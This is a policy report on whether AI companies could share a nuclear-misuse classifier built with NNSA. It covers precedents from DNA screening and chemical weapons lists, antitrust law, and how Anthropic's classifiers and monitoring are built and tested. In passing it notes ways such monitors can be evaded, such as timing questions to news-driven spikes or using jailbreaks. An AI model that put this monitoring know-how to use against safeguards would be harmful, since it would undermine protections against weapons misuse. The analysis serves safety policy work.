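Horvitz took advice from Microsoft's cybersecurity staff, who deal with similar problems in ordinary software. When researchers find a "zero-day", a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, they commonly tell the maker privately and wait for a repair before announcing it. The DNA team worked in confidence for ten months to test and repair the screening tools. It delayed publication until the repairs were in wide use, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

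The team also needed a rule for deciding whom to tell. Its members reasoned that they could include anyone with the tools and skill to reproduce the experiment within a few hours, because telling such a person would add little danger and might bring in a useful colleague.

In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that not all of the tools reliably detected the test sequences at first. After the repairs, the tools detected on average 97% of the sequences that computer measures rated as more likely to be dangerous. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* notes that a small fraction still got through. The 97% figure also relies on computer predictions of which sequences would be harmful, so it doesn't measure how many real attacks the repairs would stop.

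The participants shared the problem and a way to test for it, while the software makers kept their own tools. Each maker could fix its tool differently, which avoids some of the blind spots that everyone would share with a single classifier. Similarly, NNSA or the Forum could give each AI company the nuclear test prompts that its classifier got wrong, and the company could fix the classifier without seeing anyone else's.

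#### Who may read the details

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Before publication, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to reveal. Some wanted the team to publish everything so that other scientists could check and extend the work, while others wanted more restraint.

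The team settled on tiered access, which gives vetted people more sensitive detail than the public receives. It sorted its data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. IBBIS manages access, and researchers who request it must give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

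IBBIS can also release material if the danger passes, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment so that the programme would not depend on yearly grants. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. NTI has recommended a similar approach for AI models that work with biological data, according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*.

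This is probably the best model for sharing nuclear test prompts with outside researchers, who could check Anthropic's published results. But the DNA team had created the sensitive information itself, so after consulting others it could decide who received it, whereas Anthropic holds a list that NNSA wrote. If the list is legally controlled, a committee at a non-profit cannot authorise anyone to read it, however carefully it checks them.

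The team's rule about whom to tell would not transfer to nuclear information either. US law has no general exception for sharing Restricted Data with people who could have discovered it themselves, even if they may seem safe to tell.

### Public lists of dangerous chemicals

Governments have published lists of chemical weapons and their ingredients for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states that took effect in 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some industrial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

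Member states must declare certain activities with these chemicals and accept inspections, with the strictest limits on Schedule 1. Factory managers, customs officers and inspectors could not follow or enforce these rules if the lists were secret. Publishing the lists does tell a would-be poisoner which chemicals governments fear, but someone who knows the name of a nerve agent still has to obtain the ingredients and make the agent without being killed by it.

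The treaty's "general purpose criterion", rather than its schedules, defines what it forbids. Every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories need it, but using it to attack people violates the treaty.

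#### The Novichok agents

The general criterion matters because lists become outdated. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, published chemical structures in a 2008 book. Governments were reluctant to draw attention to the book, and leaked cables show that in 2009 the United States told its diplomats to avoid discussing it at treaty meetings.

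In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A woman later died after contact with the same poison. In November 2019, eleven years after the book that published Novichok structures, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1. These were the first additions since the treaty took effect. Some of the new entries cover whole families of related molecules, which makes it harder to evade the list by slightly changing a molecule.

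Even so, a gap appeared in the updated list within a year. The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020, and an obituary of one of the agents' developers, carried in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, names Navalny as a victim of the weapon. The treaty's inspectors found that the poison resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the schedules. Using it was still illegal because the treaty forbids poisoning people with any toxic chemical.

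A nuclear classifier could combine a list and a general rule in the same way. The list would cover the signs NNSA already knows, and the rule would cover any apparent attempt to develop a weapon, even if no indicator matched. The rule would be safe to publish, but a model applying it would produce more false alarms, because a treaty inspector can visit a factory and ask what a chemical is for, whereas a classifier can only infer the purpose from a conversation.

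#### The Australia Group

A second set of chemical lists comes from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among governments that began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Some of the ingredients for those weapons had come from ordinary Western suppliers. The group's 42 member countries and the European Union agree on public lists of chemicals, equipment and biological materials that need an export licence. No treaty binds them, so each government applies the lists through its own law.

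The members also notify one another in confidence when they refuse an export. They have agreed not to approve essentially the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it. This "no-undercut" policy is meant to stop a buyer from turning to another supplier.

This policy would be at least as relevant to AI companies as the lists, because it deals with displacement. A confidential notice about a blocked user could warn the next company before it sees a suspicious message. But the Australia Group's notices concern business purchases that already need a government licence, whereas a notice about a chatbot user would concern someone's private questions and could make other companies suspect an innocent student.

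The nuclear field also has public lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes lists of materials, equipment and technology on which its members coordinate export controls. A company could turn those lists into basic indicators without seeing anything from NNSA. It might catch someone trying to buy controlled equipment, but it would be less likely to recognise a conversation about designing a weapon.

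### What differs in nuclear conversations

Biological and chemical weapons require physical material, so DNA companies and export officials can stop a transaction, and a public list is less useful to an attacker, who still has to obtain the goods. A nuclear weapon also needs scarce material, but the classifier checks text before anyone tries to buy anything, and it can't use a delivery address or an export licence to judge whether the user is honest.

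The number of legitimate users makes it harder to screen nuclear questions. A DNA company serves laboratories that can explain their work, and an export official deals mostly with businesses, but a chatbot may receive nuclear questions from anyone, and asking each user for credentials would be impractical. State secrecy also limits who can help improve the screening, more than it does in biology or chemistry.

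| Precedent | What people shared | State secrecy | Physical material | Legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's biological resources | Practice documents and test datasets, among AI companies | Limited; private experts can help | The safeguard checks only words | Anyone with a question about biology |
| IGSC and IBBIS | A common protocol and database; open software | Limited | The customer needs a delivery of DNA | Mostly laboratories, which can identify themselves |
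| SecureDNA | Match results, without the list or the order | Limited; the operator hides the list by choice | The customer needs a delivery of DNA | Mostly laboratories |
| Microsoft's disclosure | Tests and repairs, among toolmakers; details for vetted researchers | Limited; the team consulted officials | The repaired tools check DNA orders | A small group of specialists |
| Chemical control lists | Lists for everyone; refusals in confidence among governments | The lists are public | The buyer needs chemicals or equipment | Mostly industry and traders |
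| Nuclear list and classifier | NNSA's list, with Anthropic | Strong, with legal penalties | A weapon needs scarce material, but the classifier checks only words | Anyone with a question about nuclear subjects |

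## Dealing with competition between the companies

Anthropic and its rivals sell similar products to many of the same customers, so even a lawful and reasonably safe transfer has to benefit both sides. A shared nuclear classifier could save the recipient money and protect the industry's reputation. It could also lead either company to lose customers, give the provider influence over its competitors, or expose both companies to an antitrust lawsuit.

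### What each company gains and loses

Anthropic spent more than a year on testing and development with NNSA. If it gives the result away, a rival gets a similar safeguard without that effort and can have its engineers improve its product instead. In return, Anthropic might get corrections from more engineers and goodwill from governments, and users it blocks might have fewer unscreened chatbots to turn to. Most of these benefits depend on what the recipients do afterwards. But Anthropic has a weaker claim to keep the advantage for itself than a company usually would, because public money paid for NNSA's part of the work.

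The recipient also has reasons to hesitate. It would depend on a competitor for updates and would have to accept that competitor's view of borderline questions. If Anthropic ran the classifier as a service, the recipient would also reveal its customers' questions to a rival. A company that had NNSA's indicators and ignored a flag could look worse after an attack than one that never had them.

Screening can annoy legitimate users, who may leave for a chatbot that answers their questions. Suppose two companies, A and B, have similar chatbots, and consider some invented numbers. If both screen for nuclear misuse, each gains 4 units a year from the lower risk of a scandal that would hurt the whole industry. If only one screens, each gains 1, because people it blocks can use the other company's chatbot. The company that screens also loses m units as frustrated customers move to its rival, and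 the rival gains m. The table shows the results for company A.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | 4 | 1 − m |
| A does not screen | 1 + m | 0 |

If m is below 1, A does better by screening whatever B does. If m is between 1 and 3, A does better by screening only if B screens too. If m is above 3, A and B each do better by not screening, even though both would be better off if both screened.

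A more accurate classifier lowers m because it raises fewer false alarms, so sharing one could be enough to make screening worthwhile. If m is in the middle range, A may need only a believable public statement that B is screening. If m is above 3, each company would want a binding promise from the other, which carries the most antitrust risk.

The example assumes that a scandal hurts both companies equally. Lawmakers might well respond to a nuclear incident at one company with rules for all of them, so each has a reason to want its rivals' safeguards to work. But a company with a good reputation for safety might also win customers from the one in trouble, and that prospect would give it less reason to help its rival prevent an incident.

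A leader whose tool becomes the standard could gain influence over its rivals as well as goodwill. *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral's commentary on cooperation between AI companies, argues that whoever helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. If Anthropic maintained the industry's nuclear classifier, it could decide how strictly to treat questions about reactors, and a stricter setting might hurt a rival with many energy customers more than it hurt Anthropic. Anthropic could also delay fixes. There is no evidence that it plans to do either, but a rival's managers would have to consider the possibility before relying on the tool.

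Some of these companies also have a financial interest in one another's success. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, according to aicentral. Amazon might therefore be more willing than Meta to adopt an Anthropic product, but such ties could make regulators more suspicious of cooperation.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* also mentions earlier trials, in which the Forum passed on lessons from Anthropic's published jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports to researchers at other members.

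The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission. Members can share information about who might be responsible and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, including help with nuclear weapons.

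The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. The nuclear examples in the table's last column are hypothetical.

| Permitted use | What it covers | Possible nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Threat intelligence, including profiles of attackers | Watching for someone another company has identified |
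| Safe development of models | Safer training, including synthetic data that closes known gaps | Training a model to refuse questions like the concerning test prompts |
| Incident response | Preparing for safety and security incidents | Planning what staff should do after a serious flag |
| Model evaluations | Benchmarks and red teaming | Running Anthropic's test prompts on another classifier |
| Safeguards | Better defences against known methods of attack | Repairing a classifier after a jailbreak |
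| Safety research | Research on responsible development and independent evaluation | Studying why classifiers confuse reactor questions with weapons questions |
| Safety guidance | Internal policies and compliance procedures | Writing rules on which nuclear questions a model may answer |
| Monitoring and detection | Systems that detect unusual behaviour or potential misuse | Running a classifier built from the indicator list |
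| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing gaps in a company's own systems | Checking which indicators an existing classifier misses |

These limits partly protect the provider's intellectual property. For example, a rival could use Anthropic's prompts to test a safeguard, but not to improve its chatbot's physics. The limits also keep prices and business plans, which matter most in antitrust law, out of the exchange. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it has not publicly explained how it would detect or punish a breach.

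### Whether a nuclear indicator list fits

Nuclear risks are among the agreement's concerns, but the indicator list does not clearly belong to any of the three categories. Someone who asks for help with a weapon may not be exploiting a flaw in the model or trying to break into it, and the list does not describe the model's capabilities.

Related material fits these categories better than the lists and classifiers do. A jailbreak that defeats the nuclear classifier is a vulnerability, and NNSA's findings about what Claude can do would be information about a capability of concern. A warning about a blocked user might count as information about a threat if that person had tried to manipulate the model, but probably not if they had only asked an alarming question.

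The permitted uses are of limited help because they govern what a company does with material after receiving it. A company could use the indicator list for monitoring, but that does not establish that the agreement allows another company to send the list.

The members have nevertheless read the agreement broadly enough to develop their biology and computer security resources under it. If its categories can include those, the members could probably include nuclear indicator lists and classifiers too, or sign a short amendment. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its February 2026 progress report that it also wanted to share tools that were too sensitive to publish.

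That report named no nuclear resource. The agreement's wording is therefore unlikely to be the main reason, and the law on nuclear information and the need for NNSA's consent seem more serious obstacles. The companies may also have put biology and computer security first, since the Forum can work on those subjects with its members' own specialists. NNSA, however, is not a party to the agreement, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

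The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies stop sharing information if they expect doing so to bring a regulatory penalty, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It recommends keeping voluntary exchange separate from mandatory incident reports to the government, so that a company can discuss a near miss without triggering a formal investigation. This would make companies more candid about a failed nuclear classifier, but the public would be less likely to hear of the failure.

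### When cooperation becomes collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition.

Safety may not count as a benefit that can justify restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, includes a warning that this decision may prevent agencies from excusing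 a loss of competition on safety grounds.

Sharing an indicator list or a set of test prompts with another company should raise few antitrust problems, because the recipient still decides what its chatbot answers. The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and distinguished them from talks about prices, output, customers, costs or strategy. Nuclear indicators resemble that technical information, but the agencies wrote the statement to address cyberattacks.

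An agreement on what every chatbot will refuse is riskier. Suppose six companies promise one another not to answer detailed questions about uranium enrichment. A nuclear fuel company whose engineers want that help can no longer get it by switching providers, because the six have stopped competing on a feature that some lawful customers value. If they agreed to refuse only help with building a bomb, far fewer lawful customers, if any, would lose something they value. A precise classifier therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

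Shared bans need similar care. One company can warn another that it has closed an account and leave the other to investigate. If all six agree to ban anyone that one of them has banned, the arrangement starts to look like a boycott, and one mistake could cut an innocent researcher off from most leading models. The companies would also run a greater risk if they agreed not to supply businesses that refused to install the classifier.

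Mondaq recommends that companies define a safety project narrowly, share as little commercially sensitive information as possible, and keep making their own decisions. Companies could discuss why a nuclear classifier missed a prompt without revealing how many customers it had blocked or when the next model would come out. Each company could also set its own threshold score for flagging a conversation.

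#### What officials and lawyers think

Current and former antitrust officials mostly think that companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies with a specific concern to meet with the department. Jonathan Kanter, one of his predecessors, said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more suspicious. Mondaq quotes him as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use the combination to keep competitors out.

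The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Part of the reason may be that Amodei was also calling for AI development to slow down, which would affect competition far more than exchanging test prompts would.

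Companies that want certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed project. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an antitrust exemption, but several wanted such letters or other guidance. One pointed out that companies have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The survey asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the experts might have been less concerned about a shared classifier. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

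Companies have had little guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the agencies' general guidelines on the subject in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still revising them. According to Just Security, a legal and policy journal, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Legal reviews take so long that busy researchers may not ask for permission, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to conduct these reviews.

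Lawyers have some reason to be careful, because private plaintiffs can sue even when the agencies see no problem. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a suit by four consumers who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The allegations concern the pace of development, but they may make companies more cautious about announcing that they will screen if their rivals do. Such announcements could help in the middle range of the worked example.

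### Legal protection for sharing threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 strengthened protection for companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another or with the government. It exempts this sharing from antitrust law, protects the companies from liability, and keeps commercial information given to the government confidential, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains.

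Since the act's original term ended on 30 September 2025, Congress has renewed it only for short periods, and it has lapsed twice, during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. In February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively until the end of September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported the next extension, in a stopgap spending bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, had held up a longer renewal because he wanted it to address free speech concerns.

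As of November 2026, the act was due to expire on 11 December. The House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep the extension. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* noted that the Senate had not begun floor debate on its version of the bill.

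Even if the act were permanent, it would probably do little to help companies share the nuclear list. Someone who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb is not attacking a computer system, so a warning sign in that conversation is hard to describe as a cyber threat indicator. A company might have a better case if it shared a technical method someone used to get past the classifier.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would come closer, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage*, from Banks's office, argues that existing law lets companies share information about cyber threats but has no comparable provision for AI-specific threats. One industry supporter, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, described the bill as covering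 CBRN risks as well as cyber risks, loss of control and foreign adversaries. If that description is right, the bill could protect the exchange of nuclear indicators.

To receive the protection, companies would have to prove that their conduct qualified and give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal. A company could therefore share the nuclear list with more confidence, but the bill might not protect an agreement to ban the same customers.

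An earlier proposal by Representative Bob Latta shows how such an exemption can extend beyond sharing information. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have protected companies that shared information or assistance in good faith and exclusively for AI security. A separate clause would have protected joint strategies to reduce the risks through delay. Companies need only the first protection to share a classifier, and critics of AI cartels worry far more about the second.

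Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. The bill was still unfinished in early November, so companies could not yet rely on the exemption.

### Sharing to stop model copying

The companies have cooperated against a common commercial threat despite legal uncertainty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three rivals were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were using the answers of American models to build their own.

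This kind of copying relies on distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" and can reproduce many of its abilities at much lower cost. Companies often distil their own models, and some let customers distil them for products that do not compete with theirs. The three companies were looking for "adversarial" distillation, which breaks their terms of service. Distillation requires sending the teacher a great many questions, so a company that learns what suspicious traffic looks like on another company's service may recognise it on its own.

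*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by US officials that this copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year. An unnamed person familiar with the findings supplied the figure. OpenAI confirmed its participation, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the report leaves open how much information the companies exchanged and whether it helped.

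The copying is also a safety risk, because a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, and many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. But the companies also have an unusually clear commercial incentive to share warnings about it. All three lose money to the same competitors, and each can use a rival's warning to protect its own product without annoying ordinary customers. A nuclear classifier mainly prevents a rare disaster whose harm would fall on the public, while any customers it drives away cost the company money immediately.

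Distillation is only one case, and the Forum's members have also cooperated where profits were less directly at stake, as in their work on biological prompts. Still, the distillation case suggests that antitrust worries and rivalry don't fully explain a lack of nuclear sharing. If the companies wanted to exchange nuclear test prompts as much as they wanted to stop distillation, their lawyers would probably find a way, at least for material that NNSA was willing to release.

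### Companies outside the Forum

Sharing only through the Forum would help six of the richest AI companies and leave out new developers, foreign developers and most developers of open-weight models, although Meta, a member, releases some. A start-up with few safety staff might benefit more from a finished safeguard than Google would.

Companies that share information can also gain an advantage by excluding competitors. Suppose large customers or the government began to require a nuclear classifier that met NNSA's standard. If only Forum members could get the indicator list and test prompts, a new company might lose contracts because it could not build or test a comparable one. PYMNTS reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers in this way.

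A new standards body could make the problem worse. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to create their own safety standards organisation, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The organisation could maintain test prompts and publish common requirements. But if its founders wrote a rule that suited their own classifiers, outsiders would have to follow a standard they had no part in setting.

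The Forum can reasonably answer that it had to start with some group of companies. Its members run many of the most capable models, and a small group can build trust and check security more easily than a large one. Each new holder of the nuclear list would also make a leak more likely. These are good reasons to limit who receives the list and the classifier's weights, but much weaker reasons to withhold the working method, which a newcomer could use to approach NNSA on its own.

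In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on the expansion. The three updates on its *FMF Information Sharing* page, the latest from that month, do not report that a trial had begun. "Other frontier AI companies" would presumably include xAI and perhaps Mistral, but might not include a start-up that adapts someone else's model or a cloud company that hosts open-weight models for thousands of customers.

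## Testing a shared classifier on another company's traffic

Even if the companies overcame the legal and commercial obstacles, a classifier that works for Anthropic might perform poorly on another company's traffic. That company's users may write in other languages or ask about nuclear subjects for other reasons, and its chatbot may answer in a different style. The public evidence consists of one test on synthetic prompts and Anthropic's short account of how the classifier performed on live Claude conversations.

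### The test on synthetic prompts

In Anthropic's published test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts, but Anthropic did not say how many were concerning and how many were benign.

The three figures are enough for an estimate. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, every mistake was a concerning prompt that it missed. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

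0.052 × c = 0.038

which makes c about 73%. Out of 300 prompts, about 220 would be concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12. These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, so they could be off by several prompts.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false positive rate were 3.7%, a test of 80 prompts would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result rules out rates above roughly 3.7% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Based on about 220 concerning prompts, the true detection rate is probably between 91% and 97%.

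Both calculations treat the prompts as a random sample of real conversations, but Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples and later described them as clear cases. Real conversations may be less clear because a student asks a vague question that sounds alarming or a weapon-maker hides the purpose of a question.

The score may also be too high because Anthropic revised the classifier after each round of NNSA's comments. If Anthropic tested each version on the same prompts, later versions could have scored better on those prompts without getting better at classifying new ones. Axios reported that synthetic prompts were used for both training and testing, which would cause the same problem unless Anthropic kept the two sets separate.

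NNSA checked the labels, so the test is good evidence that the classifier can reproduce the agency's judgement on clear cases. It provides much less evidence about how many false alarms another company should expect.

### Why a low error rate can still swamp reviewers

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, the share of conversations that are concerning. Suppose a company's users have one million nuclear-related conversations, and 100 of them are concerning. The classifier catches about 95 of the 100. The other 999,900 conversations are benign, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

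Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are in fact concerning. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table shows the result for three false positive rates. The last column shows the result after adding a second check that clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. All the numbers except the detection rate and the 3.7% limit are invented.

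| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Precision after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 64% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% | 95% |

All three rates are compatible with Anthropic's test, but the workloads would differ greatly. At five minutes per flag, one person could review 1,000 false alarms in about two weeks, but 37,000 would take more than a year and a half.

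A much larger test could distinguish these cases. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a company would need to run the classifier on about 3,000 benign conversations with no false alarms. For 0.01%, it would need about 30,000. Companies can collect that many without help from NNSA because most of their nuclear traffic is harmless, but confirming that the sampled conversations are benign is harder.

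The base rate also differs between companies. A chatbot popular with engineering students might receive many more nuclear questions than Claude without receiving any more from weapon-makers. If only 10 conversations in a million were concerning, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give a precision of about 1% instead of 9%. Anthropic's experience with flagged conversations would then be a poor guide for the other company, even if the classifier made the same kinds of mistakes there.

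Low precision is easier to accept if a flag only leads to a second check. It becomes a serious problem if the company blocks the conversation or closes the user's account after a single flag, because nearly everyone it punished would be innocent.

### What happened on Claude

Anthropic reported that live conversations were "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic prompts, but that the classifier still did well. The mistakes Anthropic described were the false alarms set off by news from the Middle East.

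Hierarchical summarisation could clear those chats because it reviewed them together. A conversation about a country's nuclear programme may look suspicious on its own, but a hundred similar ones in the same week look like a reaction to the news. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms this step removed, or whether it cleared any conversation that deserved attention. A cautious weapon-maker might avoid detection by asking questions during a crisis, when many harmless conversations would look similar.

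Anthropic had not designed the hierarchical summarization step specifically for nuclear questions. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe using it to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer, which Anthropic launched in October 2024. They call the method promising but early research.

The best evidence of detection on live traffic came by accident. During routine work, some of Anthropic's red teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged their prompts. They could not have adapted their questions to it, so this was a fairer test than one its builders had arranged. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any. Prompts written to be concerning may also be easier to recognise than those of someone trying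 to avoid notice.

Anthropic has not published a count of real attempts at nuclear misuse that the classifier caught, and the only publicly confirmed catches are the red teamers' prompts. Real attempts do occur in other fields. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

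It is also hard to find a classifier's misses in live traffic. Staff see the conversations that the classifier flags and can recognise false alarms, but they have no reason to read the ones it passes. In the example with 100 concerning conversations among a million, the classifier would miss about five. Reading 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would give only about a 5% chance of finding any of them. A company can learn much more by planting test prompts in its own traffic, as the red teamers unintentionally did.

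These results date from August 2025, and Anthropic does not appear to have published newer ones. The July 2026 *System card* for Claude Opus 5 describes real-time classifiers as protection against chemical and biological weapons, and its table of contents lists no nuclear section. A company considering using the classifier would need to ask Anthropic for current figures.

### Turning a written list into a classifier

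Anthropic has explained how it builds classifiers from written rules, but not whether it built its nuclear classifier this way. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the method for Constitutional Classifiers, the company's main defence against dangerous answers. The written rules form a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three groups: prohibited uses, uses that may be legitimate but also bear on a serious threat, and clearly permitted uses.

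For nuclear subjects, helping someone design a weapon would be prohibited and explaining how a reactor makes electricity would be permitted. A question about detecting undeclared enrichment might fall in between, because an inspector and someone hiding an enrichment plant could both ask it. NNSA's indicators would help most in writing this middle group, since an ordinary company could write much of the other two.

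A language model then generates synthetic prompts and answers for each group. Anthropic fine-tunes (further trains) another language model on these examples until it blocks the prohibited exchanges and allows the permitted ones. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and train again. The version Anthropic deployed in May 2025 covered only biological weapons, but the company was considering extending it to other CBRN threats.

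Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They later improved their classifiers by adjusting the score at which the classifiers blocked a conversation and by varying the training examples more widely. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

A successor system, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has a constitution covering all four CBRN domains. It reads each answer together with the question that prompted it, because an answer can look harmless without its context. It works in two stages:

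1. A "linear probe" watches every conversation. As Claude writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations, and the probe multiplies them by learned weights to give a score. This costs almost nothing because Claude has already computed the activations.
2. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the conversation too. Anthropic fine-tuned this one from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

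The first stage can tolerate many false positives because it only passes conversations to the next stage. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in which the first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

That 0.05% is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so it does not estimate how the nuclear classifier would perform. If 1% of conversations were about nuclear subjects and every flag fell on one of them, the system would be flagging 5% of nuclear conversations. A company that wants to know how often a nuclear classifier flags engineers has to measure the rate among nuclear conversations separately.

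#### Applying the list directly

A company doesn't need to train a classifier if it gives the list to a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard as its policy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), these models reason through the policy before giving a label and show their reasoning. If NNSA changed an indicator, the company could edit the policy and use it at once.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for subtle subjects where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier and can wait longer for a label. Nuclear misuse fits the first two conditions well. Whether the company can wait depends on how it uses the label, because a delay matters little in monitoring but could annoy users if every answer had to wait.

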